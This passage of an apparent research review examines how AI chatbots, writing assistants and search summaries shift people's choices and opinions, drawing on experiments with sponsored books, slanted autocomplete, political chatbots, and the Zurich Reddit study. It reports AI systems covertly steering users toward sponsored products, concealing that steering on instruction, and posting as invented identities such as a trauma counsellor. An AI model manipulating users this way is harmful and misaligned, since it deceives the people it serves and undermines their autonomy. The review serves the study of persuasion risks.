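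Warnings about persuasion have larger and more consistent effects, and they seem to work partly by making people argue. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, people who had seen the chatbot's instructions reported counterarguing about half a point more on a seven-point scale. DiGiuseppe and Robison used a language model to compare conversation transcripts and found that people given the stronger warning wrote and argued more. These people showed little sign of using the warning as an excuse to dismiss ChatGPT without thinking.

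Participants who get no warning therefore seem to hold back objections they could make. This is the best evidence that existing tests already capture some influence that people haven't scrutinised much. Disclosure halves the usual effect, but that doesn't show that half of the effect comes from a lack of scrutiny. People reported their counterarguing after they had rated the policy, so some may have been justifying a rating they had already given. People who argue more also don't necessarily weigh the evidence better. DiGiuseppe and Robison had told ChatGPT to stay truthful, so their warning made people more resistant to a correction that most economists would accept.

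The protection also depends on people noticing the warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency*, 98% of the people who saw only the AI label remembered it, but the label appeared before the chat and stayed on screen throughout. The man at the stove might never notice a similar label above his search summary.

### Varying claims, quality and attention together

Researchers could test whether the number of claims acts as a cue by randomly varying that number, the claims' quality and people's attention in the same experiment. Some people would receive a few claims and others many, in messages of the same length. The claims would come from sets that other people had already judged strong or weak. Half the participants would do a second task while reading. Petty and Cacioppo's 1984 experiment also varied number and quality, but it changed how much students had at stake instead of distracting them,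 and it used at most nine arguments.

| Explanation | Undistracted readers | Distracted readers |
|---|---|---|
| Each claim adds a little | Extra strong claims help much more than extra weak ones | Extra claims help less, because people take in fewer of them |
| One claim happens to convince | Extra strong claims help until people meet one that convinces them | People need a longer list to have the same chance |
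| The number is a cue | Quality matters more than number | Many claims persuade more than few, even when they are weak |

This design would distinguish the cue explanation from the other two, but might not distinguish those two from each other. To do that, researchers could ask people beforehand which arguments they find most convincing, then show some of them only their top choice. If that one argument worked nearly as well as a long list, the list probably persuades by including the right argument for each person.

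The result would also show whether existing evaluations understate or overstate how far long, weak answers move distracted people.

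## Experiments in which AI influence comes with another task

An AI assistant that helps someone shop, write or look something up can influence them while they are thinking about something else. An evaluation built around a debate would miss this. In experiments that imitate these everyday uses, most people don't notice that the AI favours one side, and many move towards that side anyway. It is harder to tell whether they were paying little attention to what the AI wrote.

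### Choosing a book

For *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi and colleagues ran two studies in early 2026 with 2,012 people who read e-books at least one or two days a week. Each browsed a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles and chose one to receive afterwards. A fifth of the books they saw were "sponsored". Software picked these at random, so they suited the reader no better than the rest. Someone choosing a book at random would pick a sponsored one about 20% of the time.

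One group used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The other four groups told a chatbot what they wanted, and it showed them the sponsored book first. The chatbot ran on one of five leading models. It described every book neutrally to one of these groups and tried to steer the other three towards the sponsored one. One of those three groups also got a warning and saw "Sponsored" labels, while for another the chatbot was instructed to hide the steering.

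| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promotes sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promotes them, with warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promotes them and hides its intent | 40.7% | 9.5% |

The detection score multiplies the share of participants who reported bias by the average share of the books they named that were actually sponsored. When the chatbot promoted books without a label, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the books they named were sponsored, which gives a score of 17.9%. Participants who reported bias were usually right about which books the chatbot was promoting, but more than three-quarters reported no bias.

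The chatbot praised the sponsored books and wrote about 67 more words on them than on the others. It described the other books flatly or attached warnings to them. Someone who asked for a detective novel might get an enthusiastic paragraph about the sponsored title and then a line on each of the others, with a warning that one is "slow to get going". Playing down the alternatives predicted people's choices better than praise did, but the chatbot praised nearly every sponsored book, so the researchers had little variation in praise to analyze.

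After choosing, participants could keep their book or take $1 instead. Between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no reliable difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people who had just gone along with it should have been more likely to take the money. This seems too strong. The books in the catalogue cost $7.40 on average, and most people in every group gave theirs up for a dollar, so they can't have cared much which one they had picked. With about 400 people per group, the studies could also have missed a difference of a few percentage points. When participants then learned which books were sponsored, the share keeping theirs fell by about 5 points in each of the three groups with a promoting chatbot, and by a negligible 1.2 points in the search group.

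Hiding the promotion made it less effective. In the bookshop study, which randomly assigned people to the labelled or hidden version, the share choosing a sponsored book was 14.8 percentage points higher with the labelled one. To avoid notice, the models in the hidden version had toned down their sales talk, cutting the extra length of sponsored descriptions from 67 words to 29. Kalla's eight-week stealth chatbot was also less effective than an openly persuasive conversation. Staying unnoticed apparently requires giving up some persuasiveness, though the hidden version in the bookshop still beat the neutral chatbot by 13.8 points.

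These effects can't be compared in size with a shift on a 0 to 100 policy scale, because most people have no reason to insist on one promising novel over another, while someone who opposes a tax has to give something up to support it.

### Writing with a slanted assistant

Much of the research on slanted writing assistants goes back to *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote unaided. When the others paused for about 1.5 seconds, GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, suggested how to continue in grey text. They could accept the suggestion word by word or keep typing. Without telling participants, the researchers had set the model to argue for some of them that social media is good for society, and for others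 that it is bad.

People with an assistant were about twice as likely to argue its side in their posts. In a survey after the writing task, 45% of those whose assistant had favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written unaided. The favourable assistant moved opinions towards its side by 0.22 SD, and the critical one by 0.19 SD.

Few participants noticed the slant. Of those whose own view matched the assistant's, 10% said its suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed with it. Most participants also thought the assistant had not changed their argument.

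The paid participants wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took only 11.5% wholly from the AI, so the assistant's influence probably wasn't just a result of people accepting whatever appeared to finish sooner. Haste did play some part. On a scale from −1 to 1, the assistant shifted the posts of people who finished in under 160 seconds by 0.38, and those of people who took four to six minutes by 0.20.

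Accepting suggestions saves typing, so some people may have finished quickly because they let the AI write for them. The comparison therefore doesn't clearly show that people who make less effort are easier to influence. It is also based on what people wrote, and someone in a hurry can accept a sentence they don't believe.

Williams-Ceci, Naaman and colleagues later extended the work to topics such as the death penalty and voting rights for felons, in two experiments with more than 2,500 people. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who saw slanted suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale. About three-quarters of those with an assistant called its suggestions reasonable and balanced.

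Half a point is about 12% of that scale's range. The average open conversation in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues moved people 9.4 points out of 100, so slanted suggestions may persuade about as well as open argument. This comparison is rough because people in the two studies rated different political issues on different scales.

The shift also appeared among people who accepted none of the suggestions. In the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted less of its text, so this group probably included many who disagreed with it. That makes their shift toward the AI's position more striking.

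Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026), in *Reactive Writers*, looked for the reason by interviewing 19 people straight after they had written with a slanted AI assistant. Interviewer and writer watched a replay of the session, pausing it whenever a suggestion appeared. The writers found the suggestions hard to ignore. One said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

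After reading a suggestion, the writers mostly asked themselves whether they agreed with it. This took less effort than thinking of something to say, and was an easy test for a suggestion to pass. One writer had planned to stress the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, harassment and mental health because they "weren't wrong", and never wrote the planned essay. The writers felt in control throughout because they could always delete the text.

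The records of 1,291 writing sessions from the 2023 experiment fit this account. People wrote more about the topics the AI had brought up, even when Bhat and colleagues counted only the words people had typed themselves. The suggestions seem to have displaced people's own thoughts, as distractions did in the laboratory. But here the persuasive message was itself the distraction, so the more attention people paid to it, the less they had left for their own ideas.

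### Search summaries and everyday answers

The experiment in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* is the closest to the man at the stove. Its four topics even included artificial sweeteners, along with raw milk, fluoride in water and genetically modified food. Every participant saw 12 search results in random order, four stressing benefits, four stressing harms and four neutral. Most also saw a 100-word AI summary that picked out only the benefits or only the harms.

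Compared with no summary, summaries of benefits made attitudes 0.38 points more favourable on a six-point scale, and summaries of harms made them 0.40 points less favourable. Both shifts are about a quarter of a standard deviation. Only summaries of harms reliably shifted people's intentions and policy support. Moving a summary of harms from the middle of the page to the top added 0.26 points to its effect on attitudes.

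The summaries contained only information from the results below them, so they can't have worked by giving people new facts. They may have worked by repeating one side's points, or by appearing first and influencing how people read the rest. The researchers suggest that participants relied on mental shortcuts, but they did not test this directly.

Summaries of benefits more easily swayed people who knew less about the topic. For summaries of harms, familiarity with the topic made no clear difference to attitudes. This weakly supports the idea that uninformed people are easier to influence in general.

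AI summaries can be slanted without anyone intending it. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,912 people read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and the 1968 student protests of the Third World Liberation Front. Those who read summaries that GPT-4o had written with no instruction to take a side expressed slightly more liberal opinions about the events than those who read the Wikipedia entries. In research covered by UC San Diego's *How much does chatbot bias influence users*, AI summaries altered the sentiment of reviews in 26.5% of cases, and this affected users' decisions.

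### Assistants that lean politically

Experiments have also found that political chatbots can shift voters' views without being told to persuade. For *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), Potter, Lai and colleagues recruited 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still expected to face Donald Trump. Those assigned to an AI had five exchanges with one of three models about the two candidates' policies. The researchers had not told the models to favour either candidate, but all three presented Biden more favourably. His lead over Trump in the sample grew from 0.7 to 4.6 percentage points, and 24% of initially neutral voters moved towards him.

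*The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which voters discussed a policy issue with a model and moved 3.5 percentage points towards the model's position. The effect did not depend on how interested they were in politics. This is one of the few direct comparisons between interested and uninterested people, and it fits the idea that both accept much the same share of what they receive. But everyone in the experiment had to take part in a discussion, so uninterested people couldn't tune out as they might at home.

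People in both experiments may not have known that the AI favored one side, but they were talking about politics and presumably paying attention to it.

*Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024) reports two experiments with models that the researchers had made liberal, conservative or neutral. In one, people formed opinions on unfamiliar political topics. Participants didn't know about the slant beforehand, and it affected their opinions and decisions whatever their own politics. Those who recognised the bias were influenced as much as those who didn't.

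### Reading closely and still missing the bias

The bookshop results suggest that people paid some attention to the chatbot's text even though detection was low. The neutral chatbot also put the sponsored book first, so people who didn't compare books would have taken it, yet only 26.8% chose a sponsored one. The share rose to 61.2% when the chatbot changed what it wrote, so people must have taken in some of the text. They may still have skimmed it and treated a long, warm description beside several short ones as a cue to choose that book.

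The search experiment has better data on attention. About 20% of participants were wrong about whether they had seen an AI summary. Those who were shown one but did not report seeing it still spent a median of 63 seconds on the page, compared with 70 seconds for those who noticed it. The label was in small print, so some of those who did not report a summary may have read it without realising that an AI had written it.

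When the researchers repeated their analysis without the people who had answered wrongly, the summaries accounted for 5.9% of the variation in attitudes, up from 5.2%. If people who overlooked the summary had been much easier to influence, leaving them out should have made the effect smaller. This is only indirect evidence, because some of the people left out had seen no summary but reported seeing one.

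| Study | What it recorded about attention | What it recorded about awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues, books | Two attention checks, but no measure in the main text of how closely people read the chat | Whether people noticed bias, and which books they named |
| Jakesch and colleagues, posts | Writing time and how much AI text people accepted | Whether people found the suggestions balanced |
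| Bhat and colleagues, interviews | Writers' own accounts of reading suggestions | Writers' own accounts of being in control |
| *AI summaries in online search* | Time on the page, and whether people said they had read the summary | Whether people noticed a summary |

None of these measures is very precise. Time on a page doesn't show where someone was looking, and the writers in the interviews may have misremembered their reasons even with a replay in front of them. More importantly, researchers didn't randomly assign people to pay more or less attention in any of the four studies. The studies provide good evidence that people can be influenced without noticing, but not that inattentive people are influenced more.

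### Whether warnings help

In the bookshop experiment, the warning and labels roughly doubled the detection score, but the share of people choosing sponsored books fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which could be due to chance. If people had followed the AI only because they didn't know it was biased, telling them should have reduced its influence considerably. However, the margin of error allows for a fall of around 12 points, and the unlabelled version ran about three weeks earlier, in the first study, so the two groups were not randomly assigned from the same pool.

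Science News reports that a disclaimer didn't protect people from the slanted writing assistant's influence either. The disclaimer resembled ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes, so people couldn't learn from it that the assistant was pushing a position.

Warnings have worked better in open political conversations. DiGiuseppe and Robison tested a milder and a stronger version of a warning about political bias. The milder version reduced persuasion by 23%, nearly as much as the stronger one, although the warning made almost no difference on two topics. A warning about errors can also help when a task has right answers. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, such a warning helped people who were classifying tissue samples with an AI that was sometimes wrong.

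The difference may depend on what people can do with the warning. Someone who learns that a chatbot will argue for higher taxes can start thinking of objections, but learning that a novel is sponsored doesn't reveal anything wrong with the novel. A writer who knows that the suggestions are slanted still needs a next sentence, and there is already one on the screen.

### Who took part

The people in these experiments were using AI in a more ordinary way, but they had still signed up for a study. Salvi and colleagues paid participants $2 for about 11 minutes and recruited only people who had agreed to take part in studies involving deception, which may have made them more suspicious than ordinary shoppers. They also told participants not to look up the books elsewhere, which removed one of the easiest ways to check what the chatbot said.

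Jakesch and colleagues excluded the 8% who failed an attention check before the writing task. Participants in the search study earned $1 and took a median of four and a half minutes to finish. They could not click on any of the results, so they could only read the page, and they stayed on it for more than a minute and a half on average.

The bookshop experiment also selected people for their interest in the product. Salvi and colleagues turned away 3,726 people, about 65% of those who answered the screening survey, because they didn't read e-books often enough.

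## Field experiments on AI and other political messages

Participants in the bookshop experiment knew they were in a study, and they used its chatbot for a few minutes. Kalla and his colleagues tested a stealth chatbot over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used the stealth chatbot, which argued against each person's view on an economic policy whenever the policy came up. Another used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, then had a single conversation openly meant to persuade them.

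The hidden arguments shifted attitudes by only 0.034 SD, compared with 0.36 SD for the single open conversation.

The smaller effect could easily be due to chance. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 1,053 people, and the standard error of the difference between two of them would be roughly:

√(1/1,053 + 1/1,053) ≈ 0.044 SD

The margin of error is about twice that, so the true effect of the hidden chatbot could be zero or as much as 0.12 SD. Adjusting for people's earlier attitudes would narrow this range, and dropouts would widen it. Even 0.12 SD is only a third of the open conversation's effect.

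### Why the hidden chatbot did so little

Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the risk that AI persuasion poses to democracies. Researchers can pay people to sit through an argument about economic policy, but a chatbot can't make its users do so. The 0.36 SD effect therefore applies only to people who would agree to such a conversation.

This counts heavily against the idea that evaluations understate the political risk, because it comes from a direct comparison over weeks of use. How far it applies to other topics depends on how often the policy came up. The 0.034 SD is an average over the whole group, and anyone who never mentioned the policy never received an argument about it:

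average effect = share who raised the topic × effect on those who did

If everyone raised the topic, the chatbot's hidden arguments had a weak effect, moving each person by 0.034 SD on average. If only one in ten did, the arguments moved those people by 0.34 SD, nearly as much as the open conversation, but few people received them. Either way, the chatbot had little total influence on opinions about this policy. But if the second case is closer to the truth, an assistant could have much more influence on subjects people ask about every week, such as food or medicines.

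Fading may explain part of the gap between the hidden and open versions. The hidden arguments could come at any time in the eight weeks, so the early ones had time to wear off, while the open conversation came at the end. In an experiment on immigration policy, Chen and colleagues found that a chatbot's effect fell over five weeks from 0.363 to 0.206 points on their attitude scale, or 57% of its initial size. The effects of conversations in the *Science* study by Hackenburg and colleagues faded faster, to about 40% after a month. If the effect of the open conversation in Kalla's experiment had faded that much, it would still have been 0.14 SD, about four times the effect of the hidden chatbot.

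The experiment is less informative about attention because it varied whether the chatbot was open about its aim, not how closely people read its answers. Someone who asks a chatbot about a tax probably wants the answer, unlike a person who half listens to a voice assistant while driving. The chatbot also always argued against the user's existing view, and people are most likely to have objections ready when they already disagree. It might have been more persuasive with people who had no view yet.

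### AI accounts on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on people who didn't know they were in an experiment. They used r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members, where people post an opinion and ask others to argue against it. Posters award a mark called a delta to replies that make them reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers replied to 1,061 posts with AI-written arguments, without telling the posters that AI had written them.

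The researchers describe their method in *Can AI Change Your View?*. They randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of AI reply:

- For generic replies, the AI saw only the post.
- For personalised replies, it also received guesses about the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had made from their last 100 posts and comments.
- For replies in the forum's style, the researchers used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas in the past.

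The software generated 16 possible replies to each post and chose one through a knockout tournament judged by a language model. A researcher checked the chosen reply for harmful content before it was posted.

Generic AI replies earned a delta 17% of the time, personalised ones 18%, and those in the forum's style 9%, compared with 3% for human replies. Personalisation therefore made hardly any difference, much as in the *Science* study, where it added less than 1 percentage point.

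These rates come from only 478 posts, because the researchers left out any that had disappeared from the forum. If the three groups were about equal in size and none of the missing posts would have produced a delta, the AI's average rate would fall from about 15% to 7%. The comparison with humans also favors the AI, because it posted the best of 16 drafts, while the human rate includes hastily written replies. A delta may only mean that the poster hadn't thought of something before. The researchers didn't measure how far anyone's opinion moved or whether the change lasted.

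*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) describes what happened next. The Zurich team contacted the forum's moderators on 17 March 2025, and the moderators told members about the experiment on 26 April. Members objected to the hidden automation, invented identities and profiling without consent. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The preprint was taken down, and the lead researcher received a formal warning. The experiment had already finished when the objections began, though people often describe it as halted.

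Jaidka and Ahmed also analysed 1,532 of the AI's comments. The AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or personal history, in 43% of them and appealed to first-hand experience in 65%. A false claim to be a trauma counsellor could work as a peripheral cue in the ELM. But Jaidka and Ahmed analysed only the text of the comments, so they can't tell whether these claims helped the comments earn deltas.

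The Reddit experiment is evidence that AI can persuade people who aren't paid to read its arguments, but these people were attentive. They had written out their opinion and asked for objections to it. They also knew that every direct reply was an attempt to change their mind, because the forum's rules require direct replies to challenge the post, but they didn't know that an AI had written some of the replies. The inattentive people on the forum were the members who scrolled past these arguments without joining in, and the researchers did not measure their opinions.

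### AI-written adverts on Facebook and Instagram

An advert in a social media feed competes for attention with everything around it. In *How Persuasive Are LLMs in the Wild?* (2026), El Fraihi, Amieur and colleagues tested AI-written adverts on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. The adverts promoted a newspaper article on a non-political subject to people in the UK. Some had a general text, and others had a text written for women, men, young adults or older adults. The AI personalised the text by adapting its tone, or by adding themes or picking out details from the article that might appeal to the group.

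The table shows the share of people reached who liked, shared, saved, commented on or otherwise interacted with each advert.

| Audience | Image only | General text | Adapted tone | Added themes | Selected details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 26% | 21% | 27% | 26% | 25% |
| Men | 21% | 22% | 20% | 24% | 21% |
| Aged 18–24 | 24% | 20% | 26% | 22% | 21% |
| Aged 55 or over | 13% | 19% | 14% | 20% | 19% |

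Personalising the text brought no consistent benefit, and adapting the tone reduced engagement among older adults. Among everyone else, a picture with no text did about as well as the written adverts. But each advert reached only about 480 to 820 people, so the margin of error on a difference between two adverts is about 5 percentage points, and the test could have missed a modest benefit.

El Fraihi and colleagues also asked 800 people on Prolific which of the written adverts they would be most likely to engage with. Women, men and young adults most often chose the general text, which had no advantage on Meta. Older adults thought their peers would prefer the adapted tone, which did worse with their age group. The paid participants' answers therefore didn't predict how people would respond while scrolling. This is only indirect evidence against persuasion evaluations, because most of them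 measure whether people's opinions change rather than which message people prefer.

Engagement is also a poor measure of influence on inattentive people, because someone can take in an advert's point without clicking. Meta's testing tool divides the audience between adverts, then shows each advert to the people in its share who seem most likely to engage. The least interested users were therefore less likely to see any of the adverts, and the people who saw one version may have differed from those who saw another.

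The wording also affected who received the message. In a separate test, the researchers let Meta choose the audience from all UK users. With the picture alone, men made up 63% of the people reached. Adding text in a tone meant for women reduced this to 54%. Text in a tone meant for people over 55 cut their share of the audience from 14% to 8%, the opposite of the intended effect. An evaluation that assigns everyone a message can't detect these shifts in audience, which may matter more to total influence than small differences in persuasiveness.

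### Political adverts without AI

Much larger field experiments have tested ordinary political advertising. *A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment* (Aggarwal, Allen and colleagues, 2023) studied an $8.9 million social media campaign against Donald Trump and for Joe Biden in 2020. The campaign targeted persuadable voters with low or moderate political information in five closely contested states. Over eight months, it showed each targeted voter an average of 754 adverts, about three a day.

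On average, the adverts had no detectable effect on whether people voted. They raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned towards Biden and reduced it by 0.3 points among those who leaned towards Trump. The second figure is no larger than its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. A later list of five corrections, *Errata for A 2 million-person, campaign-wide field experiment*, leaves the conclusions unchanged.

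If uninterested people were easy to influence in general, this campaign should have done better, because it targeted them repeatedly for eight months. But turnout records don't show which candidate someone chose, so the experiment can't rule out that the adverts changed some people's votes. Most Americans had also heard a great deal about Trump by 2020, so the adverts had little to add.

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) hid political adverts from randomly chosen users for the six weeks before the 2020 election. The full sample was 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram. Hiding the adverts had no detectable effect on political knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates. Participants used their feeds as usual, so this is good evidence about adverts that people mostly scroll past.

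But most of the presidential adverts went to the parties' own supporters, and the most common kind asked for money. Many therefore weren't meant to change anyone's mind. Any effect from earlier in the year could also have lasted after the adverts disappeared.

The adverts could have been worth paying for even if their effect was too small to detect in a sample of tens of thousands. According to a Cato Institute brief on the study, the results rule out more than 30 net votes for every $1,000 of extra spending. That limit is far above the 6 votes per $1,000 that earlier research estimates for television.

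Political messages can have small effects even on people who are paying some attention. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising in the United States and found an average effect of zero on which candidate people chose. They then ran nine experiments of their own on personal contact, such as conversations with canvassers, and the average was again zero. People who talk to a canvasser are presumably listening at least a little. Inattention alone therefore can't explain why political adverts fail in general elections, because more engaging methods fail there too.

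Kalla and Broockman found two exceptions. Campaigns could persuade people when a candidate held unusually unpopular positions and the campaign invested heavily in finding voters who might be open to persuasion. They could also persuade voters by contacting them long before election day, but researchers found this effect only when they measured it immediately, before it faded.

These exceptions suggest that AI might sway people more on an obscure policy or an unfamiliar product than on a presidential race, whether or not they are paying attention. Salvi and colleagues' bookshop experiment fits this pattern, since few people have firm opinions about unfamiliar novels.

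Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the 2026 US midterm elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, with about 90% of it coming from Republicans. If the adverts had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. This makes a very large effect less likely, but without a control group, we can't rule out that Republicans would have done even worse without the adverts. Using AI to make an advert is also different from having an AI talk to voters, because people can still ignore the advert.

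### Comparing the laboratory with the field

The advertising experiments differ from AI evaluations in many ways, so a smaller effect could have several causes. Jerit, Barabas and Clifford (2013) made a fairer comparison. They randomly assigned people from one pool to a laboratory or field version of an experiment on news stories, and found larger effects in the laboratory.

Even in that comparison, inattention may not explain the whole difference. People in laboratories usually have to read the message, but they also tend to answer questions about it soon afterwards and have less chance to come across opposing arguments. A hypothetical example shows how these differences add up. Suppose a message moves people by 10 points in a laboratory. At home, only half of them take it in, and those who do lose 60% of the effect before anyone asks their opinion. The average shift would then be:

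10 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 2 points

In this example, the field effect is a fifth of the laboratory effect, even though people who took in the message were as easy to persuade as in the laboratory. A small average effect in the field is therefore good evidence about total influence, but weak evidence about how persuadable an inattentive person is.

*Dynamic Persuasion* (Baum, Berinsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that studies of people's actual media habits often find larger effects of partisan news than experiments do. One possible reason is that people watch the same channel for years, while most experiments show them a single story. People also choose channels they already agree with, which can make a channel look more persuasive than it is.

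### Whether repeated exposure adds up

A single message might do almost nothing and still matter if its effect built up over time. Baum and colleagues tried to test this with partisan news. They began with 7,393 Americans. Some read an article for or against legalising marijuana, while others read about grocery shopping. Some read another article a week later, and everyone who stayed in the study answered another survey a week after that.

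The researchers found evidence that one short article could still affect opinions more than a week later. Two further experiments, on breaking up large technology companies, also showed some lasting effects, though not all were statistically reliable. The researchers couldn't establish whether a second article added to the effect of the first, and concluded that doing so would take an unrealistically large sample.

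Baum and colleagues review earlier experiments on repeated messages, which gave mixed results. In one, reading partisan editorials twice moved people more than reading them once, but the second reading added less than the first. In another, repetition added nothing. Hearing the other side can also cancel out the effect.

Fading limits how far small effects can build up. Suppose an assistant moves someone by the same small amount *s* every week, and they keep a fraction *r* of their total shift from one week to the next. After *n* weeks, the total is:

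s × (1 − rⁿ) ÷ (1 − r)

If the five-week result from Chen and colleagues reflects steady fading, people keep about 89% of the shift from one week to the next. The total effect of continued exposure can then never exceed about nine times the effect of one week. At that rate, the hidden chatbot's effect in Kalla's experiment, which was 0.034 SD after eight weeks, could grow to only about 0.06 SD.

That calculation assumes that the topic comes up equally often each week and that every shift eventually fades completely, but part of a shift may last. Baum and colleagues cite research in which the effect of an article fell by about half over ten days and then stayed at that level for up to a month. If a small part of every shift were permanent, the total could keep growing for years.

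The experiments on the hidden chatbot and the 2020 advertising campaign are more useful here than those with two articles, because they measured the combined effect of many exposures, which was small in both cases. But neither tested the kind of influence Krugman had in mind, in which repetition changes what people choose before it changes what they believe. Kalla's experiment measured political attitudes, and Aggarwal and colleagues recorded whether people voted but not whom they voted for.

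## How many people AI messages reach, and what that implies for total influence

An effect of 0.034 SD, like that of the hidden chatbot in Kalla's experiment, hardly matters for one person, but a company that slanted its assistant this way could reach everyone who uses it. To estimate a message's effect on a whole population, we need to know how many people give it each level of attention and how far it moves them:

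average change = sum over all levels of attention of (share of people at that level × effect at that level)

The shares add up to 100%, so they include people who never encounter the message and don't move at all. Suppose 2% of adults read an AI's slanted answer about a sweetener closely and move 5 points on a 0 to 100 scale, 28% skim it and move 1 point, and 70% never see it:

(0.02 × 5) + (0.28 × 1) + (0.70 × 0) = 0.38 points

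The skimmers account for about three-quarters of the total influence, although each moves a fifth as far as a careful reader. If each skimmer moved 0.1 points instead of 1, the skimmers would account for only about a fifth of the total.

### Reach varies more than persuasiveness

According to *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, exposure varies so much more than persuasiveness that it usually determines which message has more impact. For example, a message that is three times as persuasive as average but reaches 10,000 people has 3% of the total effect of an average message that reaches a million.

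But people can see a message without reading much of it. At 240 words a minute, someone who pauses on a post for two seconds reads eight words. That is enough for a slogan or a party's name, but not for one of the 294-word replies in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. A long post could therefore get a million views while very few people read far enough to reach its argument.

### What it costs to persuade a voter

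Chen and colleagues estimated what it would cost a campaign to win supporters with a chatbot instead of adverts. They first compared the two in survey experiments with 10,417 people. In one experiment, people either talked with a chatbot about letting undocumented immigrants pay lower college fees, or watched a three-minute video of a teacher supporting the policy. In the other, the videos were real 30- to 60-second campaign adverts, and the topics also included the minimum wage and transgender people's use of restrooms.

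The chatbots were about as persuasive as the videos. In the first experiment, both raised the share of people who supported the lower fees by about 13 percentage points immediately and about 5 points five weeks later. Chen and colleagues used the five-week figure to calculate the cost of each extra supporter.

| Method | Cost per person | Assumed effect | Cost per extra supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
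| YouTube advert that viewers can't skip | $0.05 per view | 0.05 pp | $100 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta | $3.68 per conversation | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, advertised on Meta with a $1 reward | $2.64 per conversation | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, paid participants on Prolific | $2.39 per conversation | 5 pp | $48 |

The advert's effect is so small because Chen and colleagues assumed that on YouTube it would keep only 1% of the effect it had in the survey, the lowest estimate from any of their 12 experts. At that rate, the advert gains one extra supporter for every 2,000 views. Practitioners told the researchers that 1,000 views cost about $50 during the 2024 election.

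For the chatbots, they assumed the whole survey effect would remain. They found the cost of a conversation by buying adverts that invited people to chat. The adverts that offered no reward cost $199.74 and reached 14,523 accounts. Of these, 650 clicked and 55 wrote at least one message. Running the model added about 5 cents per conversation.

These assumptions favour the chatbots. With the experts' median answer of 14% instead of 1%, the advert would cost about $7 per extra supporter. If the chatbots also kept only 14% of their effect, they would cost about $340 to $530 per extra supporter. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbots' effect, because participants recruited on Prolific engaged more in the conversations than those from Meta. The calculation is best read as an estimate of how well chatbots might do under favourable conditions. It also counts everyone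 who comes to support the policy as a persuaded voter, even though they may not change their vote.

A conversation costs roughly 50 to 75 times as much as a view of the advert, so it has to be that many times as effective to be equally good value. A campaign can therefore afford to show adverts to people who barely watch them. A more persuasive model that doubled the chatbot's effect would halve its cost per supporter.

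Finding enough people to talk to is harder. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, and persuading 5% of them would produce 5,500 supporters. Chen and colleagues estimate that showing the Meta advert with the reward to about half of US adults (130 million) would produce 57,000. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million people, producing 21,000 supporters if the adverts keep 1% of their effect and 294,000 if they keep 14%.

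### How many voters reply

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms mostly tried to start conversations by text message. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes chatbots that can hold thousands of conversations a day. The chatbots record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group supporting the liberal candidate, Chris Taylor, sent texts from a virtual assistant to voters it had identified as undecided. More than 1.1 million people received the texts and over 10,000 replied, according to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026). In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*, a partner at Vector Political, a company that sells AI texting, puts the usual reply rate at 5–10%. But the company had sent 2.5 million texts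 that year and had only 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, about 1 per 100 texts. The difference may be because it sent several texts to each person or didn't count every reply as a conversation.

| Invitation to chat | Sent to or seen by | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Meta advert | 14,523 accounts | 55 conversations (0.4%) |
| Chen and colleagues, Meta advert with a $1 reward | 8,253 people | 102 conversations (1.2%) |
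| Wisconsin court election, texts | More than 1.1 million people | More than 10,000 replies (about 0.9%) |
| Vector Political, texts | 2.5 million texts | 20,000–30,000 conversations (0.8–1.2%) |
| One midterm campaign, texts | Number not given | 1.7% of targeted voters replied |

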